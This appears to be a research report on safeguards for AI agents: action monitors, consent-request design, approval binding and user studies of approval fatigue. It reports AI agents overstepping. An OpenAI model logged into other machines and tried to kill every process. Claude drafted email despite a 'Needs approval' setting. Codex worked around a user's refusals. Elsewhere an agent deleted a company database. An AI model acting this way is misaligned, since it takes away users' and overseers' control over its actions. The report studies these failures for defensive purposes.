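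OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" but gives no numbers, so the result can't be compared with the miss rates above. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The monitor may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions better over long sessions.

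OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to enter machines that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and did no harm only because the command timed out. Rating this miss by its outcome makes the monitor look better than it was, since the command could have stopped all those processes if the machine had responded normally.

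## How is a request for consent designed?

When a monitor can't determine whether the user wants an action, it can hold the action and request the user's consent. How much this protects the user depends on which actions trigger a request, what the request shows, who can answer it and what the answer permits.

### Which actions trigger a request

The simplest trigger for a consent request is a list of sensitive tools. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that write code to call their tools. Before the code runs, the runtime scans it for listed tools, such as those that change a database or contact an outside service. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until someone approves, unless the operator has configured automatic approval. Such a list is easy to write, but the name of a tool doesn't show what a particular call will do. If the email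 tool is on the list, the runtime pauses for approval whether the agent is sending the user a reminder or sending a customer list to a stranger.

Another option is to ask about the resource that an action touches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a filesystem for coding agents that works this way. The agent can change files in the project folder without asking. But if a program tries to read the user's private key from the home directory, YoloFS asks the user for permission, whichever command started the program. YoloFS covers only files, so emails and payments need a different trigger.

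A request can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor blocks three attempts to delete a file, and the agent then tries to read a sensitive one. The monitor would normally allow the read, but after three blocked attempts it asks the user. The monitor caught the critical step in all 95 dangerous sessions when it kept a history, and in none when it judged each step alone. The researchers wrote these sessions themselves, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the history feature works as intended.

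### Blocking or asking

NEXUS, the monitor in that example, chooses between blocking and requesting consent by reviewing the agent's whole plan before any of it runs. The plan is an ordered list of steps, each with a tool name, arguments, required permissions, an estimated cost and a category (file, database, network or computation). Each step also has flags for whether it is irreversible and whether it involves sensitive data.

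NEXUS can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or return it to the agent for revision. Revision is useful when a plan is broader than necessary, such as when it deletes every file matching a pattern but the task concerns only one file.

Nine written rules and a scan of the arguments produce a list of violations, each with a severity from low to critical. A scorer then estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe. The scorer is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and it uses nine features of the plan, such as its length and whether it deletes anything. NEXUS goes through the following list and applies the first line that fits:

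1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise ask.
3. A high-severity violation: ask.
4. A medium-severity violation: return the plan for revision.
5. None of these: ask if the risk score is at least 0.70, otherwise allow.

Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on 128 synthetic plans, each labelled with the correct intervention. NEXUS chose correctly for 64.1% of the plans, compared with 36.7% for a baseline that used the written rules without the scorer.

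The scorer helped NEXUS choose the right intervention but didn't improve its detection of unsafe plans. With or without it, the monitor caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and wrongly stopped one of 25 safe ones. The entire gain came from 35 plans with one critical violation. NEXUS correctly blocked all 35, while the baseline without the scorer asked the user about them.

A rule that blocked every plan with a critical violation would also have handled these 35 correctly, but the researchers didn't include one in their comparison. Their baseline was also weak. Blocking was the correct intervention for 235 of the benchmark's 428 plans, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored about 55% on the full benchmark. The reported training, validation and test sets contain 300, 63 and 128 plans. That is 491 in total, more than the benchmark's 428, so some plans must appear in more than one set.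 If the researchers chose the thresholds on plans that were also in the test set, the 64.1% is probably too high.

NEXUS did worse on 200 plans the researchers wrote without reference to its rules. They report an accuracy of 43.5%, although their table of verdicts implies 48.5%. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 55.5%. NEXUS never returned a plan for revision, though this was the correct choice for 40 plans. It also asked the user about roughly half of the 71 plans it should have blocked. Asking is a natural choice when a monitor is uncertain, but it leaves the user to decide the difficult cases.

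Hossain and colleagues also give a formula for weighing the interventions, which assigns a cost of 0.3 to asking and 1 to blocking. It adds a penalty if an unsafe plan runs without a request, but none if the user approves an unsafe plan. Under this formula, asking is always cheaper than blocking. A more realistic comparison would include the chance that the user makes a mistake:

```
cost of asking   = c + p × a × H
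cost of blocking = (1 − p) × B
```

Asking the user about an action costs c + p × a × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × B. Here, p is the chance that the action is dangerous, a is the chance that the user approves it if it is, H is the resulting harm, c is the cost of the interruption, and B is the cost of blocking a harmless action. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of causing $1,000 of damage, a mistaken block costs $50 and an interruption costs $1. Blocking then costs $40 on average, and asking costs $1 plus $200 × a. Asking is cheaper only if the user would approve fewer than about one in five such dangerous actions, so the right choice depends on how attentive users are.

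### What the request shows

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They judged that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had switched off requests. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. Some reports fall into both groups.

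Clearer wording would have directly addressed only a minority of the 105 cases, since in most of them nobody read a request. It might still have helped indirectly. Zhong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that frequent, uninformative requests lead people to approve everything, but incident reports can't establish this. The reports also can't show how often requests fail, because people rarely file one when a request works.

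One of their examples shows how uninformative a request can be. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder up. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, edited the file with a command called `sed` and searched the result. The effect was much simpler:

| What the request showed | What the command did |
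|---|---|
| A script of several commands, including `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` | Changed "hello" to "replaced" in `/home/user/foo` |

A programmer could work out the effect from the script, but many users couldn't. Even a programmer couldn't tell what a command such as `python3 setup.py` would do from the command alone, because it names a file without showing its contents.

To describe an action's effect, the runtime has to determine that effect before the action becomes final. When a program tries to open a protected file, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file's path, the operation and the program's name. When a command changes files, YoloFS lets it run but keeps the changes separate from the real files. The user then reviews a list of what the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can accept or discard the changes. This avoids a request before every command.

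The agent can also use this list to catch its own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three, it took the damage for normal changes. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to review, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the missing folder.

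The wording of a request can also push the user towards an answer, so the requests in Yan's study described each action without recommending approval.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose an agent asks its user to approve the purchase of two office chairs for $300, and the user agrees. Before the agent submits the order, the shop's page reloads and the quantity changes to 20, for a total of $3,000. If the runtime recorded only that the user approved "the purchase", the order for 20 chairs goes through.

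The runtime has to bind the approval to the exact action that the user saw. For an online purchase, it first records the order's details in a fixed format, including the shop, item, quantity, total, delivery address and payment card. It builds the request from this record, so the user sees the same details. Just before the order goes out, the runtime creates a second record from the order and compares the two. If the user approved 2 items but the order is for 20, the runtime stops the order and asks again.

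European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, and that a change to either invalidates the code. This would stop the order for 20 chairs because the total has changed. It wouldn't stop an order for a different item at the same price, or one sent to a different address. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require an approval for an agent's action to cover every argument of the call.

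For some actions, recording the full text of the call isn't enough. If a user approves `python3 setup.py` and someone then edits the file, the same command may do something different. For such actions, the runtime should also record a fingerprint of the file's contents.

*Janus* (2026) describes a runtime that binds each approval to the proposal the approver was asked about. Binding ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, but the request itself may still be wrong. In a test with loan requests, the runtime's checks refused every loan that the model declared to be over the limit, but they let a few others through because the model's declaration understated the request.

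### Who may answer

An approval is worthless if the agent can produce it. Kodathala and colleagues point out that this can happen when the user approves an action by typing "yes" in a chat that the agent can also write to. The runtime should therefore accept answers only through a channel that the agent can't use. YoloFS, for example, rejects any decision that comes from a program on the agent's side. Otherwise, an agent could approve its own requests or rewrite the rules that trigger them.

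The person who answers a consent request needs to know enough to judge the action. For example, the administrator of a computing cluster may know who owns a job but not whether an employee wanted to send a particular email. Some systems let a model answer instead, as Codex does in Auto-review.

### How far an approval reaches

An approval can cover a single action, a session or all similar future actions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people whether an imagined assistant could share particular data of theirs with a tool. Participants could allow or refuse the request once, or make their answer permanent. On average, they chose "always share" for 34% of requests and "never share" for 11%, so they wanted the assistant to ask again in more than half of cases. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment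 but only 22% of those about finance, which suggests the default should depend on the kind of data.

A permanent approval needs a clear boundary, and commands are often a poor way to set one. In the earlier example, Codex offered not to ask again about commands beginning with `sed -i`. Accepting this would let the agent edit any file it could reach with that command. Approving only the full script would be safer, but the agent would probably never generate the same script again, so the approval would save no requests.

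YoloFS applies a permanent approval to a file or folder. It has five settings: allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but ask before changes, always ask, and deny everything. A folder's setting applies to its contents unless the user sets a different one for a particular file.

Zhong and colleagues compared how often agents requested permission in 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code averaged 0.4 requests per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, completing 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it asked only when a command had to leave its sandbox. A program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the results measure interruptions, not the quality of decisions.

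A rule based on one decision may also fit later cases badly. A user who lets an agent send one report to an accountant hasn't necessarily agreed to let it send every future report. Yan cites an evaluation with simulated users in which a permission assistant had this problem when it turned single decisions into broader rules.

Letting the user edit the proposed rule can help. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can write "grant access to calendar for July", and a model translates this into a formal permission that the user can change before it takes effect. If the agent later needs more access, the dashboard shows which permission is missing.

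A permission can also have numerical limits. Kodathala and colleagues propose letting users leave some details of an action open, but only within stated bounds and for a fixed number of uses. For example, a user could allow three orders from one shop, each under $50, until Friday.

### When an approval ends

An approval for a single action should expire as soon as the action has run, or the agent could repeat a payment that the user approved only once. It should also expire if the agent doesn't use it within a set time, because circumstances change. A user who agrees to sell shares at today's price may not want the agent to sell them next week.

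Session approvals can last longer than users expect. Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and found that permission to delete files in a folder didn't carry over to a new session. But the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when they reopened it. They found no way to revoke the permission within the app, and the wording of the request had wrongly suggested that the permission would end with the task.

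Revocation is also rare in research systems. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of these six allow it only between sessions. Even when a user can delete a permission, the agent may keep its access through another one. For example, if a user of AC4A has separately granted access to October's calendar and to the whole year's, deleting the October permission has no effect. The permission for the whole year still covers October, and the user has to notice the overlap.

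### What happens if nobody answers

If a request gets no answer, the safest default is to deny the action. YoloFS does this after a time limit, and so does Claude Code for the most destructive deletions in a terminal. The runtime in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* keeps the agent waiting until someone responds. Waiting is just as safe, but an agent that asks at midnight may do nothing until morning.

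Denying a request can also cause problems. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's files to a new server, refusing the next step might leave some files in each place. A well-designed runtime would therefore request the necessary permissions before the move begins. It could also let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

### Who sets permissions and who enforces them

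In many systems, users can set permissions in advance for software to apply, rather than make all these decisions one request at a time. Michael and Roesner classified their 21 proposals and five commercial agents by how users set permissions and how the system enforces them. Some systems appear in more than one row, and one proposal has no entry for enforcement.

| | Proposals | Commercial agents |
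|---|---|---|
| **How users set permissions** | | |
| They write them in everyday language | 6 | None |
| They choose from fixed options | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT's chat mode |
| They label data as public or private | 3 | None |
| They write structured rules or programs | 3 | None |
| They can't set any | 5 | ChatGPT's agent mode |
| **How the system enforces them** | | |
| Ordinary code checks each action | 12 | Claude |
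| A model judges each action | 3 | Claude, Codex |
| A model writes code that checks actions | 4 | None |
| The user decides on each action | 3 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT's chat mode |
| An outside tool checks actions | 1 | None |
| Nothing beyond the agent's own compliance | 1 | Claude Cowork |

Most of the proposals use ordinary code for enforcement, while four of the five commercial agents rely at least partly on the user's decisions. In ChatGPT's chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that fell under a permission and found no way to approve any in advance. When the commercial agents didn't leave a decision to the user, they usually left it to a second model, which users had little control over. In Codex, for instance, users could switch Auto-review on or off only for all tools at once.

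The software may also not follow the option a user selects. When Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" for email drafts, it created a draft without asking. The request it sent to the email tool included a note that no approval was required, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm because nobody receives it, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked.

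### Confirmation in browser agents

Consent requests are harder to design for an agent that controls a web browser, because the same kind of click can open a menu or send a payment. A button's text may not match what the button does, since whoever controls the page can write anything there.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser agent that asks for consent before an irreversible action such as a payment. It reads the website's address, the recipient and the amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and displays them in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter. It acts only if the user approves. It checks the details again just before submitting the form, and if the amount has changed, as in the example of the office chairs, it stops and asks again.

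Irshad and colleagues tested the design with five open-weight models on 24 scenarios that included attacks and legitimate tasks. At least 68% of attacks succeeded against every model without the confirmation card, and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The researchers simulated the user's answers, so the results show that the card displays the right information, but they don't show whether people read it.

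ChatGPT's agent mode, the commercial browser agent in Michael and Roesner's review, gave users much less control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for its remote browser or to approve or deny its actions. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission to do the same. They tested it in May and June 2026, and their chatbot tasks centred on email, so the agent may behave differently before a purchase or in a newer version.

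### Predicting the user's answer

A runtime could also ask less often by predicting the user's answers. Wu and colleagues used the answers from their survey to build an assistant that does this for data sharing. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy, along with confident predictions based on people who answered similarly.

Wu and colleagues' assistant predicted 85.1% of users' decisions about sharing correctly. Users had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so always predicting yes would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the assistant was right only 66.9% of the time. Examples from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

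The errors matter more than the average accuracy, because the assistant would have shared information in 15.2% of the cases where users had refused. Accuracy also varied between users. It was perfect for about one in eight, but only 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

The assistant would probably work less well in practice than these results suggest. Wu and colleagues tested it only on decisions that users had made permanent, and left out those where users wanted the assistant to ask again. People felt least able to give a general answer in the excluded cases, so those may also be the hardest to predict. The study also covered only hypothetical data sharing, and a person's willingness to share a flight number is weak evidence of whether they would let an agent delete their files.

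The assistant can make fewer errors by answering only when it is confident. With a strict threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user.

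## Do people stop dangerous actions when they are asked?

A consent request protects users only if they refuse dangerous actions. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse them. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action an agent took refused 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

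### Approval fatigue

Security researchers studied careless approval in web browsers and phones long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. It also cites a 2013 study which found that the design of a browser warning strongly affects whether people heed it.

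Coding agents can ask users for permission far more often than a browser does. Zhong and colleagues explain that some users turn off these requests because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. Each request about a routine action uses attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one, so a monitor that asks about 500 actions a day may not be safer than one that asks about five. If Turan is right, people should catch fewer dangerous actions as they answer more requests.

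### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester did.

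The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
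| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. This calculation assumes the testers would have answered the same way with auto mode running. They might have paid less attention if they had known a model was also checking, or more if they had received fewer prompts.

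The testers were least useful on the dangerous commands that auto mode failed to block. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only 6. Some commands may have been harder for both to recognize as dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the commands, so outsiders can't check this.

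Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits Turan's account of attention, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers were in each group.

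Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Chance has little effect on the overall result, because the sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger problem because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that a command in a test environment couldn't do any harm. It's also unclear how much they knew about programming, and people can't be expected to refuse a command if they don't know what it does. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog.

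Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. It does not report a false-positive rate from the same sessions for the testers or auto mode.

Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the study doesn't show whether everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven or one person in seven reads every prompt and notices nearly all of them. In its March post on auto mode, Anthropic conceded that the feature is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it compares auto mode with the average tester.

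### Overreach in a simulated day

Yan studied people who don't work in software and gave them more familiar decisions. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The day involved 11 actions that the assigned tasks required, such as booking a $35 ride, and seven cases of overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

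Yan divided the participants into three groups. The 34 people in the first group had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, which had 44 people, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The 35 people in the third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

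The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach, the second 53.9% and the third about 40% (97 of 245 actions). The participants weren't refusing indiscriminately, because the group asked to approve every action still completed 94.1% of the required actions, the group with model-assisted review completed 96.9%, and Yan reports that completion was also high with standing rules.

The table shows how often people approved each kind of overreach when the assistant asked them.

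| Overreach | Approval for every action | Model-assisted review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
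| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The 53.9% for model-assisted review measures the participants' decisions, not the model's. Yan had the model judge each of the 18 actions once, before the study, and used the same verdicts for all participants. The model allowed eight required actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. Blocking all ten would have stopped every case of overreach, but also three required actions.

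Participants in this group knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. They still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the request. They answered 10 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but this didn't make them more likely to refuse. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the approvals, because the session was so short. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds on its 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

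The standing rules were supposed to settle decisions in advance, but participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, the rules referred 199 of the 245 cases of overreach in this group to the participant, blocked 31 and allowed 15. Participants approved 133 of the 199 requests, so nine in ten of the overreach actions that went through had a person's explicit approval.

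Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without affecting any required action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open. But "ask" is less cautious than it seems, because it provides no protection if the person then says yes.

It's unclear why people with standing rules approved more of the requests they received. Their "never" rules had already blocked some of the actions they felt most strongly about, which could explain part of the difference. But this can't be the whole explanation. When we count automatic blocks as refusals and automatic approvals as approvals, 60% of the overreach still went through in this group, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel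 they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

People also approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about what an assistant should do in similar situations. In the group with standing rules, 56 requests involved overreach that the participant had ruled out in those answers, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they read the details, which is a legitimate reason to ask again. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so this feeling is a poor measure of protection.

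Yan's study has no company behind it, but it has other weaknesses. It had a single author and no formal ethics review, and it used a script in which nobody's money or messages were at stake. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan recruited the last participants specifically for the standing-rules group, which had been smaller than the other two. This later recruitment doesn't explain the result, because the gap was larger without it. Among the 94 people in the initial sample, the standing-rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample.

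That initial sample contained only 16 people with standing rules, against 34 and 44 in the other groups. Random assignment with equal odds would rarely produce groups this uneven. If more people abandoned the version with the extra setup step, those who remained may have differed from the other participants. The comparison between standing rules and model-assisted review is also weaker than the other one, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

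### Why the refusal rates differ

Dangerous actions were much more common in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so anyone asked to approve every action needed to refuse about two in five. Anthropic's testers each received one dangerous command. For anyone who had already answered 50 prompts, that was less than 2% of the total. People tend to look less carefully for something they rarely find, but neither study varied the frequency of dangerous actions, so it's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

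Malicious actions were even more common in an experiment by Hossain and Shayoni's team, where 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious actions. With a conventional prompt that gave only a short description, participants refused 45% of the malicious actions. This is a lower rate than in Yan's study, so how often malicious actions appear can't be the only factor in whether people refuse them.

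The information in the request also matters. In two-thirds of the malicious requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, the danger depended on something the agent had done earlier. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share. The conventional prompt showed only the last step. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and linked the relevant earlier steps, participants refused 76% of the malicious actions.

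But along with this improvement, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and approval of harmless actions fell from 92% to 86%. With only 20 people per type of prompt, the exact rates are uncertain. The volunteers also came from social media, and the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance. They warn that habituation may become the main risk when bad actions are rare, as they usually are outside an experiment.

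Yan's participants had easier text to judge than Anthropic's testers. "Read your private messages" is plain English, while a shell command may be hard to interpret even for someone who reads it carefully. Anthropic calls its commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't report whether the testers recognised the danger when someone pointed the command out to them. We therefore can't tell how many approvals came from inattention and how many from lack of knowledge.

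The participants also had different jobs. Yan's participants only had to make decisions, which Yan told them was "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were there for a coding study, so the permission prompts interrupted their work, which is closer to how people use a coding agent.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also tried to avoid priming participants to look for danger, by having them work with agents on realistic tasks without presenting the study as a security test. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, participants rarely noticed when a compromised agent deceived them. Li, Dai and colleagues studied deception rather than permission prompts, but their result supports the idea that people who are busy with a task miss more than people assigned to supervise.

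Finally, the studies define a bad action differently. Anthropic used commands that would be dangerous in almost any project. Yan counted everything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. If we leave out the call, the group asked to approve each action blocked 68% of the overreach. The broader definition makes Yan's participants look less careful than they were, so the gap between the two studies is probably larger than it appears.

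Experts also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by hand reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When reviewers disagree this much, some of the approvals a study counts as wrong are differences of opinion.

In the example used earlier for the formula comparing asking with blocking, an action had a 20% chance of causing $1,000 of damage, and blocking it cost $40 on average. Blocking is the better choice because asking costs more at all three of these approval rates: about $174 if users approve dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, $82 at the rate of Yan's first group, and $49 at the lowest rate in Hossain and colleagues' study.

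If the chance of damage is only 2%, blocking costs $49, because it would usually stop a harmless action. Letting the action run without asking would cost $20, and asking costs about $18 at the rate of Anthropic's testers. Asking therefore saves only about $2 compared with letting the action run, which is hardly worth the interruption, because users this inattentive prevent so little damage.

### What approval statistics show

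Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. In March, Anthropic reported 93%. The company argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and never makes a mistake would approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI's model reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of the 720 actions in the snapshot described earlier, or 99%. Researchers can tell whether people are paying attention only if they know which requests are dangerous, as they did in the experiments.

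Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they don't approve everything it proposes. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, even if they see no danger in it. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects how often users disagree with Claude more than how well they spot harmful actions.

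Many users also choose not to be asked about some commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as broad. The share of rule-writers who let practically anything run is therefore either almost everyone or about half, depending on whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, which isn't clear.

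In addition, 62% of users had turned on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. However attentive users are, they can't refuse an action if they have switched off the request for it.

These figures are better evidence that people find the requests burdensome than the approval rate is. But the choices weren't necessarily all reckless. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a harmless command, would count toward the 62%, and bypassing permissions can be sensible in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

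Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of their sessions and users granted more autonomy as they gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Interrupting can work when an agent drifts off course over several minutes, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with a single request.

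### Why people approve without reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests, interviewing 18 and then surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default.

Familiarity was the main reason for paying less attention. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and said "after that, I stopped caring". This decline in care is consistent with approval fatigue, although it can also be a reasonable response to an agent that has worked well so far.

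One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work said he wouldn't read anything and would just test the result. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save time. Some paid less attention because they relied on a sandbox to limit the damage.

Many practitioners try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This strategy is sensible, but it works only if people can recognise an unusual request at a glance. People approved 910 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, which suggests that they often can't.

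People may also describe their own behaviour too favourably. In the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 13.6% of testers refused Anthropic's dangerous command. These figures don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups differ and a person can pay attention and still misjudge a command. Salerno and colleagues recruited their respondents through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

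Even when a user carefully refuses a request, the agent may still reach the same outcome another way. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He believed it had worked around his refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit he had in mind. A user who denies access to a password file may mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a simple "deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two.

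An approval can be just as ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. An assistant that predicts permissions from past decisions, as Wu and colleagues' does for data sharing, may therefore learn from a tired user's answers and go on approving requests the user would have refused after reading them.

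## Do monitors and consent requests reduce harm in use?

A monitor that catches nine in ten dangerous actions in a test may still prevent little harm in practice. The agent may rarely attempt such actions, or it may get the same result another way after being blocked. To measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, researchers have to run agents with and without it and count the harmful outcomes. Few studies have done this, and most of them used simulated tasks.

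### Harm in real Claude Code sessions

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a reversible local change, 7 was damage to a live system (such as deleting rows from its database) and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

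Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users had to turn auto mode on themselves at the time, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic still recommends reviewing an agent's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users already worked that way, manual sessions included more of the work that could cause level 7 harm, and they would look worse even if auto mode prevented no harm.

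The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. If, for example, the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, it would have found serious harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would make auto mode slightly worse.

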